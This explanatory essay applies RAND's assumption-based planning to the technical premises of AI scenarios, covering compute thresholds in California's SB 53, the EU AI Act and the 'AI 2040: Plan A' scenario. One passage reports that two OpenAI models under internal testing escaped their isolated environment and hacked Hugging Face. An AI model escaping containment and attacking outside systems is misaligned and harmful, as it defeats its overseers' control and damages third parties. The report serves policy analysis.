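# Assumption-based planning for the technical premises of AI scenarios

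## The five steps of the method and the technical premises of AI scenarios

Assumption-based planning (ABP) is a five-step method for testing a plan by examining its assumptions. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, developed it mainly to help the US Army plan for the middle and long term. The user starts with an existing plan, lists what it assumes about the future, and identifies the assumptions that could plausibly turn out false and would force a change of plan if they did. The user then decides what to watch for and what to do now.

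The same test suits scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence. These scenarios tend to end in conclusions about politics, security or jobs, which often depend on beliefs about the technology, for example that present methods will keep working or that the best systems will stay expensive to build. Writers often leave these beliefs unstated, and a reader who accepts the conclusion has accepted them too.

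### Origins in Army planning

In the 1980s the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which works out how the Army should fight, ran a planning exercise called Army 21 that relied on extending current trends as far as 30 years ahead. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, recall that extrapolating that far seemed "of dubious merit" even then. Two other RAND researchers, Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988), in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, called projections over 30 to 40 years highly speculative and suggested that the Army compare several visions of the future instead.

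In 1987, James Dewar, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleague Morlie Levin began work on an alternative to planning from trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), a report they wrote with Carl Builder and William Hix, gave the first general account of the method. They argue against planning from trends partly on grounds of probability. A trend-based planner gathers data, extrapolates the trends, selects the ones that matter, combines them into a "most likely" world and plans for that world. Dewar and colleagues think this is a good foundation when the most likely world has a chance of about 50 percent or better. In uncertain times the chance is far lower, because that world combines several separate guesses. If it depends on five independent trends, each with an 80 percent chance of continuing, all five continue only about one time in three.

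Dewar and colleagues also object to the usual remedy, which was to plan for a worst case. The planner combines every threat into one scenario and writes a detailed plan for it. When one of the threats recedes, the planner can't tell which actions to drop without starting again. ABP ties each action to a named assumption, so when planners learn something new about an assumption, they know which actions to reconsider.

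The method became more useful than its inventors could have expected when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up soon after. Army planners found that the kind of doubt they had associated with 30-year forecasts now affected their plans for the next few years. RAND went on applying ABP, first for the Army and later for others. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), still the fullest guide, lists uses by all four US military services, a large water district, universities, a small specialty shop and a Fortune 100 company. Dewar writes in the preface that the fundamentals had changed little over the most recent applications.

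Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. The definition deliberately covers such assertions whether or not they are true. In their example, a statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks looks like a fact, but it comes from indirect measurement, so a planner should treat it as a judgment that could be wrong. Assumptions also need not be written down, and many of the dangerous ones are beliefs so familiar that planners no longer notice holding them.

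### The five steps, applied to a dinner

Dewar introduces the steps with an example that requires no expertise, a plan for a quiet dinner for two on Friday on the patio of a good restaurant.

The first step is to identify the plan's assumptions. The dinner plan assumes that both people are free on Friday and that the restaurant has a table on the patio. It also assumes decent weather, manageable traffic and enough money to pay the bill. A planner will list all of these after a few minutes' thought. Dewar adds one that the planner could easily miss, that the guest likes seafood, the restaurant's speciality. A seafood allergy would ruin the evening, but a planner who has noticed the assumption can simply ask when inviting the guest. Much of the value of ABP comes from finding assumptions like this one. The plans of an international alliance may contain hundreds of assumptions, most of them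 unstated.

*Step 2: find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.* A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. (The 1993 report used the word "important" instead, with a warning that it was not meant in its everyday sense.) A vulnerable assumption is one that some plausible event could break within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. The horizon matters because almost any assumption can fail given unlimited time. For the dinner, the horizon is Friday night. The assumption that the guest is free is load-bearing in every version of the plan, but it is vulnerable for a first date and probably not for a spouse's birthday. A guess about traffic may well be wrong, but it is not load-bearing, because a ten-minute delay would not force a significant change in the plan. Only assumptions that meet both conditions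 go on to the next step.

The third step is to set signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. If the guest answers "no", the planner needs a new plan. A forecast on Friday morning of rain that evening is an earlier, less definite warning that the patio is in doubt, and it leaves the planner time to act. Each signpost is tied to a particular assumption, so the planner doesn't have to watch everything at once.

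Step 4 is to define *shaping actions*, which are things to do now to make an assumption hold. Phoning for a reservation secures the table, and checking the fuel gauge protects the assumption about arriving on time. Assumptions about the weather can't be shaped. Dewar and colleagues also use the term for actions that help an assumption fail, when the planner decides on reflection that failure would be better.

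*Step 5: define hedging actions.* These are things to do now to be better prepared if the assumption fails anyway. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, since a repair makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour today whether their car would be free on Friday is a hedging action, since it doesn't prevent a breakdown but lets the dinner go ahead if one happens. To think of hedges, the planner has to imagine the failure in some detail, because different failures need different hedges. The neighbour's car helps if the breakdown happens at home, but for one halfway to the restaurant, Dewar suggests having joined an automobile club.

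The numbering makes the method look more sequential than it is. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all depend on the first two, because a planner cannot monitor an assumption, protect it or prepare for its failure until someone has identified it, but they do not depend on one another. The planner can speak to the neighbour before deciding which engine noises count as a warning, and can book the garage without doing either. Dewar and colleagues note that the choice of a hedge is independent of the signposts, but in practice its timing may depend on them, especially when the hedge is disruptive. Moving the dinner indoors means giving up the patio, so it makes sense to wait for the forecast.

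A planner can also stop before completing all five steps. In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century. Dewar and colleagues carried out only the first two steps, then gave the results to the Army's own planners to complete the remaining steps.

### Building futures by breaking assumptions

Scenario planning, the practice of describing several possible futures and preparing for each, was well established in business before ABP existed. The two overlap, since the fifth step of ABP usually involves writing short scenarios, which RAND calls "worlds". They differ in where the futures come from. In ABP, each world describes a future in which a named assumption has failed.

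Scenario writers usually start with the outside world. They ask what forces could shape the future, how each might turn out, and which combinations are consistent. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this approach. Its five scenarios came from consulting experts, identifying the parameters that could steer AI development, and sorting through combinations of parameter values, a technique called morphological analysis. The scenarios are not written around any one reader's plan, so a government, a company or a charity could use them.

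An ABP user starts with a plan and builds scenarios in which its assumptions fail. For example, the assumption "the car will get us there" leads to a scenario in which the car stops on the main road, and the plan's owner doesn't need to ask why that scenario is relevant. Dewar presents this as a remedy for a common problem, that consultants deliver well-researched scenarios that clients struggle to connect with their decisions. The method requires an existing plan, and it never produces a future in which the plan's assumptions hold, however much that future may matter to other people. Dewar concedes that the procedure cannot guarantee a complete set of scenarios. He claims only that starting from the assumptions the plan depends on most and that are most likely to fail makes it more likely that the set includes the most important scenarios.

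A reader can apply the same test to an AI scenario by treating its conclusion as the plan. An assumption is then load-bearing if the conclusion changes when the assumption fails. RAND drew inspiration from ABP for its own scenarios of artificial general intelligence, published in 2025. Applying the test well takes a little knowledge of how developers build AI systems and what they pay for.

### Training, inference and scale

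Leading AI models are neural networks, which are large programs made of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. During *training*, the network processes a very large body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to improve the network's performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Programmers do not write the rules that the finished model follows. Running that model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called *inference*.

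Both activities consume *compute*, the computation that specialised chips perform. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. ("FLOP per second" measures a chip's speed, not the size of a job.) The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same report. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years for a job of that size, which is why the largest training runs need whole data centres. A hundred thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would finish in under twelve days.

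*Scaling* means getting better performance by using more of these inputs. For years it meant larger models, more data and more compute in the initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training that refines the model after the initial run, and from inference-time scaling, in which a model uses extra compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers. More compute in the initial training still helps. Two models with equal training compute may now differ a good deal in what they can do, which matters to anyone who measures models by training compute alone.

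### Three kinds of technical premise

A technical premise is an assumption about the paradigm, about compute or about cost.

A *paradigm premise* is an assumption about the dominant way of building capable AI. At present, that means large neural networks that learn from text and other data and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The simplest example is "today's methods will keep improving". This premise could fail because the methods stall, as in "Plateau", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* in which AI meets technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. It could also fail because better methods replace today's, a risk that a forecaster who worries only about a stall will miss.

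A *compute premise* concerns how much computation will be available and to whom. An example is "the supply of compute will keep growing". Evidence so far supports this premise. Inside Privacy notes exponential growth since 2012, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. But past growth is a trend, and it has the weakness that the critics of Army 21 saw in trends. Bengio and colleagues name energy as one bottleneck that could slow AI progress before 2030.

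A *cost premise* is an assumption about how much it costs to reach a given level of capability. It usually takes the form "frontier capability will stay expensive", where the frontier means the most capable models of the day. A cost premise can fail while the compute premise holds, though the two are easily confused. If researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the computation, the price of a given capability falls sharply while the supply of chips keeps growing as before.

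The cost premise is the clearest example of how a political conclusion can depend on a technical belief. The argument for a scenario in which a few companies control AI in 2035 usually starts from present costs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can spend that much on one project, so the argument concludes that few will own such systems. This is a reasonable description of 2026, but applying it to 2035 requires the further premise that building a leading system will remain too expensive for most organisations for nine more years.

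That premise would fail if the cost of training a model of a certain ability fell a hundredfold, from 500 million dollars to 5 million. Universities, mid-sized firms and some criminal groups could then afford to train one, and a government that had planned to supervise AI by monitoring a handful of companies would miss them. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that high resource requirements tend to concentrate development among a few actors, while cheaper and easier training would let independent actors build powerful AI and make it harder for any single country to dominate.

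A defender of the original conclusion could reasonably reply that the large companies can use the cheaper method too, and that with 500 million dollars they will train something stronger than anyone can for 5 million. That may well be right, but "control AI" was covering two different claims. The large companies could still control the *most capable* systems after costs fall, but not every system *capable enough to do serious harm*, because the capability needed to do serious harm stays the same while the cost of reaching it drops. A scenario writer has to say which claim the conclusion makes before anyone can judge how much it depends on the cost premise.

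Whether AI development stays concentrated depends on more than the cost of training. Pavel and colleagues point out that a model's weights are a file that is easy to upload and download, so AI could spread from a few expensive laboratories if their owners chose to release it. Conversely, strict controls on advanced chips, or on who may develop AI, could keep development concentrated even if training became cheap.

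## Choosing the plan to test and its time horizon

ABP is a method for testing plans, but most AI scenarios are not plans. For example, a scenario in which only a few developers can build dangerous AI models in 2030 describes a situation but not what to do about it. Anyone applying ABP to such a scenario therefore has to supply the plan.

An assumption is load-bearing only if a plan would have to change when it failed. For example, a university and a hospital may both rely on a scenario in which advanced chips stay scarce until 2030. If chips became plentiful sooner, the university would have to reconsider whether to train its own large models. The hospital's choice between two commercial systems for reading scans probably wouldn't be affected, so the assumption is load-bearing only for the university.

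What the planner can control also matters. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, notes that one actor may be able to change what another must treat as fixed. The university can only prepare for a change in export controls on chips, but the government that sets the controls can decide whether to change them.

Some scenario writers name a decision from the start. In one study that Convergence Analysis reviews, Hua and Belfield ask how well the European Union could enforce its competition law under different paths of AI development. A planner can start testing that law straight away. In another of the reviewed studies, Kilian and colleagues combine 14 features of the future into more than 15 million possible scenarios, then use a survey of experts to reduce them to four. Anyone who wants to apply ABP to these four scenarios must first say who is relying on them and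 for what.

Suppose a government believes the scenario about 2030 and decides that, through the end of that year, it will supervise only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This *compute-threshold rule* is a plan simple enough to take through all five steps.

### Testing the conclusion or testing the plan

A planner could test either the rule or the scenario's conclusion that few developers can build dangerous models. The two tests can give opposite results for the same event.

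Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and researchers at the leading companies find a method that needs a tenth as much compute and keep it secret. The conclusion still holds, because few developers can build such a model. But the rule fails, because a company can now build one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the 10²⁶ threshold, and the government won't inspect it. Now suppose instead that chips become so cheap that a hundred companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The conclusion is then false, but the rule still covers all of those models, and the government's main problem is hiring enough inspectors.

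Testing the conclusion produces a list of what a reader must believe to accept it, with the weakest beliefs marked. This list is useful to a researcher or journalist who has no decision to make, and a scenario's author can run the test before publishing. The test can also produce signposts, but not shaping or hedging actions, because an organisation takes those with its own powers and money. Dewar and colleagues describe the five steps as moving from how to think about the future to what to do about it, and testing a conclusion covers about half of that process.

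A test of the plan can be carried through to the end, and it also uncovers assumptions that the scenario never mentions. An incident in California in July 2026 involved one such assumption. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules of the state's AI safety law, and that OpenAI has asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. A planner who tested only the claim that few companies can build dangerous models would not have found this gap, which concerns when supervision begins.

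Testing a plan gives a narrower result than testing the scenario's conclusion, because it leaves out premises the plan does not depend on, even those that matter a great deal to other readers of the scenario. A real plan is usually still the better thing to test. If there isn't one, testing the conclusion is a sensible way to find out whether the scenario is reliable enough to plan around.

### The Army's wish list

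Some documents that organisations call plans are no easier to test than a scenario. RAND learned this from the Army Modernization Memorandum, in which the Training and Doctrine Command set out how the Army should modernise its equipment. At an early stage, the memorandum listed every modernisation action worth considering, in order of priority but with no limit on cost. Dewar and colleagues applied ABP to it and learned almost nothing. The assumptions they found were very general, and the list prepared the Army reasonably well for just about anything. They learned little even from the ranking, since an organisation that can afford every item doesn't need to care which comes first.

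A list with something for every future does not depend on any particular future, so no event can show it to be wrong. It starts to depend on a particular future when planners have to leave things out. Dewar and colleagues judged the memorandum ready for ABP only after planners had cut the list to fit a budget and the responsible agencies had reviewed and adjusted it. By then the memorandum reflected a much narrower view of what would matter. This is a single case, reported by the method's inventors, but the reasoning would hold without it.

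The same defect appears in an AI strategy that promises to lead in research, protect the public, retrain workers and build data centres but budgets for none of these. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that reflect a choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations", since an army could stress defence instead. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers doesn't qualify, because no army would choose to produce bad ones.

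California's SB 53 contains both kinds of statement. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against its risks. Nobody would propose the opposite, so this statement reveals no assumption. The text also states that the law should track risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a choice, and it makes sense only if the serious danger does not come from the smaller companies. The legislature evidently saw this, because it conceded in another finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

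When a strategy avoids such choices, the planner can force them by asking, for example, how the responsible agency would divide its 40 inspectors between the largest developers and everyone else. If the answer is 38 and 2, the planner can learn more about what the agency believes from that split than from its mission statement.

A plan need not be detailed to be testable. Dewar and colleagues judge its suitability by how close it is to being carried out. They also prefer testing a plan to testing an organisation's current operations, which tend to mix old plans with improvised adjustments. They test a single, fixed version of the plan. For their work on Army 21, they used the draft concept as it stood in September 1990, although the Army went on revising it and later changed its name. The same precaution makes sense for AI policies, which their owners revise often.

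### The compute-threshold rule and the laws it resembles

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Developers of such models must publish a report on each new model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

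National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²⁶ in July 2026. The state's best-known AI safety measures since then deal with other matters. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two new laws on AI auditing. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. The threshold may change soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, though it cannot change them itself.

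The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, which Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's compliance blog, gives as 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk". The blog cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the number of models above this threshold has more than doubled since the original compliance guidance. Regulators can also designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including later deadlines and new bans, but no new compute threshold.

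Other US states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws, and CSIS describes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds common in US bills to an executive order by President Joe Biden.

Regulators have practical reasons to count FLOP. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP count suits those aims better than a judgment about how dangerous a model will be.

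The approach also has critics. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader California bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards by model size without enough regard to whether anyone used the systems in high-risk settings. OpenAI has called for national requirements based on capability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell outside SB 53's threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models.

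The compute-threshold rule is cruder than any of these laws because it has no revenue test, no power to designate a smaller model and no yearly review. A real legislature would be wise to include at least the last two, since they would partly compensate for a threshold set in the wrong place. Leaving them out makes it easier to see what the threshold depends on. The rule passes the test that the Army's list failed, because a government that supervises only models above 10²⁶ FLOP has decided not to supervise the rest.

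### How far ahead to look

The rule runs through 2030. Its planning horizon deserves a separate decision, though it could be the same date. Dewar and colleagues warn that without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable, and the second step of the method removes nothing from the list. If the horizon is too near, the planner misses some failures until it is too late to prepare for them.

Their solution is to work backwards from the time that action takes. For each assumption, the planner estimates the earliest date at which it could plausibly fail, then subtracts the time needed to shape or hedge against the failure to get the latest date to start. In their example, one assumption could fail in 25 years and the right action takes 8, so the planner can wait 17 years. Another could fail in 20 years and the hedge takes just as long, so work must begin today. The horizon is the longest time needed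 for any action that must begin today, which here is 20 years.

In AI policy, much of that time goes on passing laws and building the institutions to apply them. Some recent examples:

| Measure | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the EU AI Act | Proposed November 2025 | In force July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | In effect January 2026 | 1 year |
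| California's register of AI auditors | Law signed September 2026 | Due by January 2029 | 2 years 4 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in already regulated products | Act in force August 2024 | Duties apply August 2028 | 4 years |

These times are somewhat short. The first two leave out the preparatory work, and SB 53 followed the vetoed 2024 bill. Schedules also slip. The Council of the EU expected all the AI Act's rules to apply by August 2027, which would have made the last entry three years. Orrick attributes the extension partly to trouble producing technical standards.

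The horizon should be long even though AI changes monthly, because faster progress brings possible failures closer without making legislatures any quicker. Suppose cheaper training could plausibly put dangerous models below the 10²⁶ line by the end of 2028, two years from now. A replacement law that took about nine months to pass, like SB 53, and then 28 months to set up, like the auditor register, would be ready in January 2030. To have it ready in time, the government should have started in November 2025. It can still start today, but it will also need a quicker measure to cover the gap.

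A two-year horizon would therefore leave out much of what a government needs to consider. It would end in December 2028, before California's register is due. Two years is reasonable for decisions that an agency can reverse quickly, such as which models its staff should examine next. A ten-year horizon would be too long for the test to distinguish vulnerable technical premises from the rest, because almost any belief about AI technology could plausibly fail by 2036. Ten years suits plans for things that take that long to build or pay for, such as power stations for data centres.

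Five years is closer to what legislation requires, but four is enough for the compute-threshold rule, because the longest wait in the table is four years and the rule expires in December 2030, four years after December 2026.

ABP doesn't require planners to know what AI will look like in 2030, because an assumption counts as vulnerable if it could plausibly fail by then, even if failure is unlikely. But judgments of plausibility become looser the further ahead planners look, and a planner who thinks anything could happen by 2030 will gain little from the exercise. One remedy is to go through the assumptions twice, asking first which could fail by the end of 2028 and then which could fail by the end of 2030. Those that could fail by the earlier date need attention soonest.

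In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective policies if they respond too early or leave society exposed if they wait. Working out the latest date each action can start eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. A government can safely wait much longer for better evidence before an action that takes three months than before one that takes three years.

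AI changes quickly enough to call for frequent review, so the government could keep the horizon at 2030 and review its assumptions every few months, which takes far less work than rewriting the rule. The horizon can be provisional, since planners learn how long their actions take only as they work through the later steps. Dewar and colleagues suggest starting with a tentative date and adjusting it. If the government's planners found an assumption that could fail in 2032, and preparing for that failure would take six years, they should ask for a longer horizon.

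## Finding the technical assumptions in a scenario

Once the planner has a plan and a time horizon, the first step of ABP is to list what the plan assumes. The planner reads the plan for statements about the future, works out what its choices imply about the world, questions the people who wrote it, and shows the list to people who didn't write the plan. Most of the effort goes into finding assumptions nobody wrote down, since the stated ones are easy to collect.

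### Explicit and implicit assumptions

Dewar and colleagues call an assumption explicit if the planners have stated it and implicit if they haven't. An explicit assumption is *directed* if a higher authority imposed it, as when the Army's leaders tell planners to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. It is *elected* if the planners chose it themselves, for example by assuming that no major nuclear exchange will occur in the planning period. Planners can drop an elected assumption, but they may have no power over a directed one and may never have asked whether it is true. For California's Department of Technology, the 10²⁶ figure in SB 53 is directed, because the department can only recommend a change.

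Implicit assumptions are either *unrecognised* or *suppressed*. Both kinds appear in AirLand Battle-Future, the draft concept that RAND tested for Army 21. Its writers had not noticed that it depended on the United States having at least parity with any enemy in long-range weapons. It also depended on there still being a separate US Army in 15 years. Dewar and colleagues class this second assumption as suppressed, presumably because officers knew of it but did not want to raise the question in an Army document. A ministry that has funded a national AI company may likewise know that its strategy depends on the company catching up with the leaders, but prefer not to put that in writing.

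Dewar and colleagues recommend reviewing suppressed assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary. They also think that an honest list of assumptions gives dissenters a proper way to raise objections. In the 1920s the Army's bureaucracy restricted the study of tank warfare, which continued only because a few officers were politically skilled.

Some implicit assumptions began as explicit ones. Dewar describes organisations that carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions that made it work. Those assumptions become part of standard procedure, and eventually nobody is allowed to challenge them. People could easily forget the assumptions behind the 10²⁶ threshold too, because US states took their high thresholds from a presidential order, and legislators can copy a number without the reasoning behind it.

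Planning can also create assumptions. In another of Dewar's examples, a company learns that a competitor will soon make the same product for less, and responds by rebuilding its own factory in a novel way. The company now depends on new equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable for three years. Studying the competitor would not have revealed either assumption, because neither existed until the company chose its response.

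### How to search a plan

Ideally, a planner would find sentences of the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that", but few plans contain one. Usually the writers describe the future in general terms in one place and list their actions in another, and the planner has to connect the two. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements of what the organisation *will* do and asking what each implies about the world. "Must" is also worth marking, because it usually introduces an action the writer thinks circumstances require, and the planner can ask which circumstances.

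For each statement that reflects a choice, the planner asks what kind of world would make that choice right. If an army chooses to stress offensive operations, for example, that world is probably one that favours the attacker.

This question often reveals an implicit assumption, which the plan's owners may deny making. Dewar and colleagues found that arguing the point requires accumulating evidence from the documents. To show that AirLand Battle-Future assumed effective long-range weapons, a planner would note where the concept relied on the weapons, explain how it would suffer without them, and point out that the documents contained no discussion of what to do if the weapons failed. The last kind of evidence is often the quickest to gather. If a plan has no provision for an assumption's failure, its writers either thought the failure too unlikely to plan for or never considered it.

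Besides reading the plan itself, Dewar and colleagues recommend talking to its developers, listening at meetings, and reading speeches, testimony and the studies that came before it. Earlier studies matter especially for AI scenarios, because scenario writers borrow one another's numbers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the growth in the world's AI chips for AI 2027, a widely read scenario about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe, has its own *Compute Forecast*, whose projections draw heavily on Dean's. Similar growth rates in the two forecasts are therefore not independent estimates.

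Finally, the planner shows the list to outsiders. Dewar recommends presenting it with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites newcomers to point out an assumption that seems too obvious to have been missed. In his experience, some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way.

The list may become long. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit, though 2,000 assumptions is clearly too many. They advise against trimming the list early because the second step removes assumptions that can't plausibly fail. They want the organisation's leaders to approve any cuts before then, so that the planners don't decide on their own which dangers the organisation ignores. Missing an assumption matters less than it might seem, because the list carries over to the next round of planning and grows each time.

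### What RAND found in Army 21

For Army 21, RAND's researchers picked out about two dozen assumptions from the AirLand Battle-Future documents. They then interviewed the concept's developers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and agreed with them on a list of 23, 15 explicit and eight implicit. The researchers were mainly interested in assumptions about things the Army could not control, such as its enemies' weapons.

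Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 as examples. Some concern the Army's surroundings, such as the assumption that an enemy could come from anywhere but would more likely come from a less developed country. Others concern the Army itself, such as the assumption that it would operate jointly with the other services. Looking back, they judged that only the implicit assumptions among the nine were arguably load-bearing.

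They explain the difference with two assumptions from the concept. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent a lot of money and energy preparing to do so. But its operations would not change if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they weren't.

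Nine examples, judged afterwards by the researchers who had found them, are weak evidence for a general rule, but there is a plausible reason to expect the pattern elsewhere. Planners who write an assumption down have at least thought about it, and may have designed the plan to survive if it is wrong. They won't have done this for an assumption they haven't noticed. A planner who lists only the stated assumptions of an AI scenario has therefore probably missed some of the most important ones.

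### The technical premises of "AI 2040: Plan A"

A few AI scenarios contain their own plan, so the planner does not have to supply one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes what the forecasting group, which also wrote AI 2027, thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. AI then advances under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

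The plan depends on at least six technical premises:

| Premise | Kind | How the authors treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few companies and factories will be able to supply advanced chips | Compute | They state it |
| Governments can locate 98.5 percent of existing chips | Compute | They state it and explain the estimate in a supplement |
| A hidden project with little compute will need more than a decade to build dangerous AI | Compute | They state and model it |
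| No sudden discovery will let a small amount of compute do the work of a large one | Paradigm | They model gradual progress in algorithms and defend the rest in replies to readers |
| Training data will not run short | Paradigm | They considered it and left data out of their model |
| Dangerous AI will stay too expensive to train on a university's hardware until the deal has done its work | Cost | Alexander states it, with a rough date |

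The first premise is easy to miss. Alexander writes that establishing control over the chip supply "is easy", because so few companies design AI chips and so few factories make them. The supply is concentrated today, but the plan works only if it stays that way for as long as the deal lasts. Words like "easy" deserve the same attention as "will" and "must", since they tend to appear where a writer considers the matter settled.

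The third premise depends on another, that progress follows compute. In an online discussion, one of the scenario's authors said that a covert project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power, while the whole world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029. In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), an author gave such a project around a 10 percent chance of secretly reaching the level of top human experts before 2040. But compute would be a poor guide to the project's speed if its researchers found a much better way to use it.

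The plan's main technical choice points to the same weakness. The AI Futures Project wants AI to improve "mostly via scaling compute rather than mostly via algorithms". This makes sense where governments can count chips, inspect them and, if the deal collapses, destroy them, but can't take back a published idea. It also requires governments to keep algorithms from improving quickly, so the plan calls for regulating research and for publishing new methods, which would make it less profitable to invest in finding them.

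A podcast interview helped show how much each measure has to achieve. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, agreed in the interview that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown has to come from regulation. The scenario's authors already knew about both measures, but the interviewer found out which one they were counting on.

Readers pressed hardest on the possibility of a sudden discovery. One argued that researchers would probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publication would then spread it. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a Plan A author replied that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The reply is a reasonable argument from past experience, but the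 premise that no such leap will occur has to hold until 2040, a period in which the plan puts millions of highly capable AI systems to work.

Another commenter noticed that Plan A makes such a discovery more dangerous. The plan lets the world's stock of chips grow while holding algorithms back, so a researcher who found an overlooked improvement could apply it to far more hardware than under a plan that restricted chips instead. Dewar's company similarly came to depend on interest rates because of how it chose to respond to its problem.

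The premise about data came to light when a reader suggested that high-quality training data could limit progress more than compute by 2028 to 2030, and asked the authors to model it. They answered that they had considered it and decided it "probably wasn't worth including", but that they should think about it more. Another reader doubted that data would be a problem at all, since models can now learn a lot by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check. At this stage, a planner only needs to list the premise, not settle the disagreement.

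The cost premise most closely resembles the one behind the compute-threshold rule. Alexander warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on "academic-grade hardware", no deal that relies on inspection can work, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander expects the two countries to have a few decades before this becomes pressing. The threshold rule has to last only until the end of 2030, but as costs fall it fails much sooner than an inspection deal would, since a model can take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and still need far more hardware than a university owns.

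### What outsiders added

Comments on Plan A show how much outsiders can add to a list of assumptions. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out a political assumption, that the US government would strike a deal with China while leaving AI companies in private hands. In a separate discussion, another reader questioned the premises behind the scenario's economic growth. The economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

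The reader asked whether this growth depended on three unstated premises. One was that investors would keep paying for data centres until AI earned enough to justify the expense. Another was that shortages of grid connections, memory chips and factory equipment would not delay construction for years. The last was that robots would learn to build power plants, mines and factories reliably.

Not all of these were missing. The reader acknowledged that the authors had modelled some of the physical shortages, so the disagreement was about how large those shortages would be. An author replied that the bottlenecks exist but are not tight enough to prevent the growth in the scenario. On investment, the author conceded that funding could collapse but thought it unlikely, because AI companies seem close to automating both AI research and a large share of office work, which would keep their revenue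 growing. On robots, the author replied that anyone who expects automated AI research soon should probably expect capable robots soon too.

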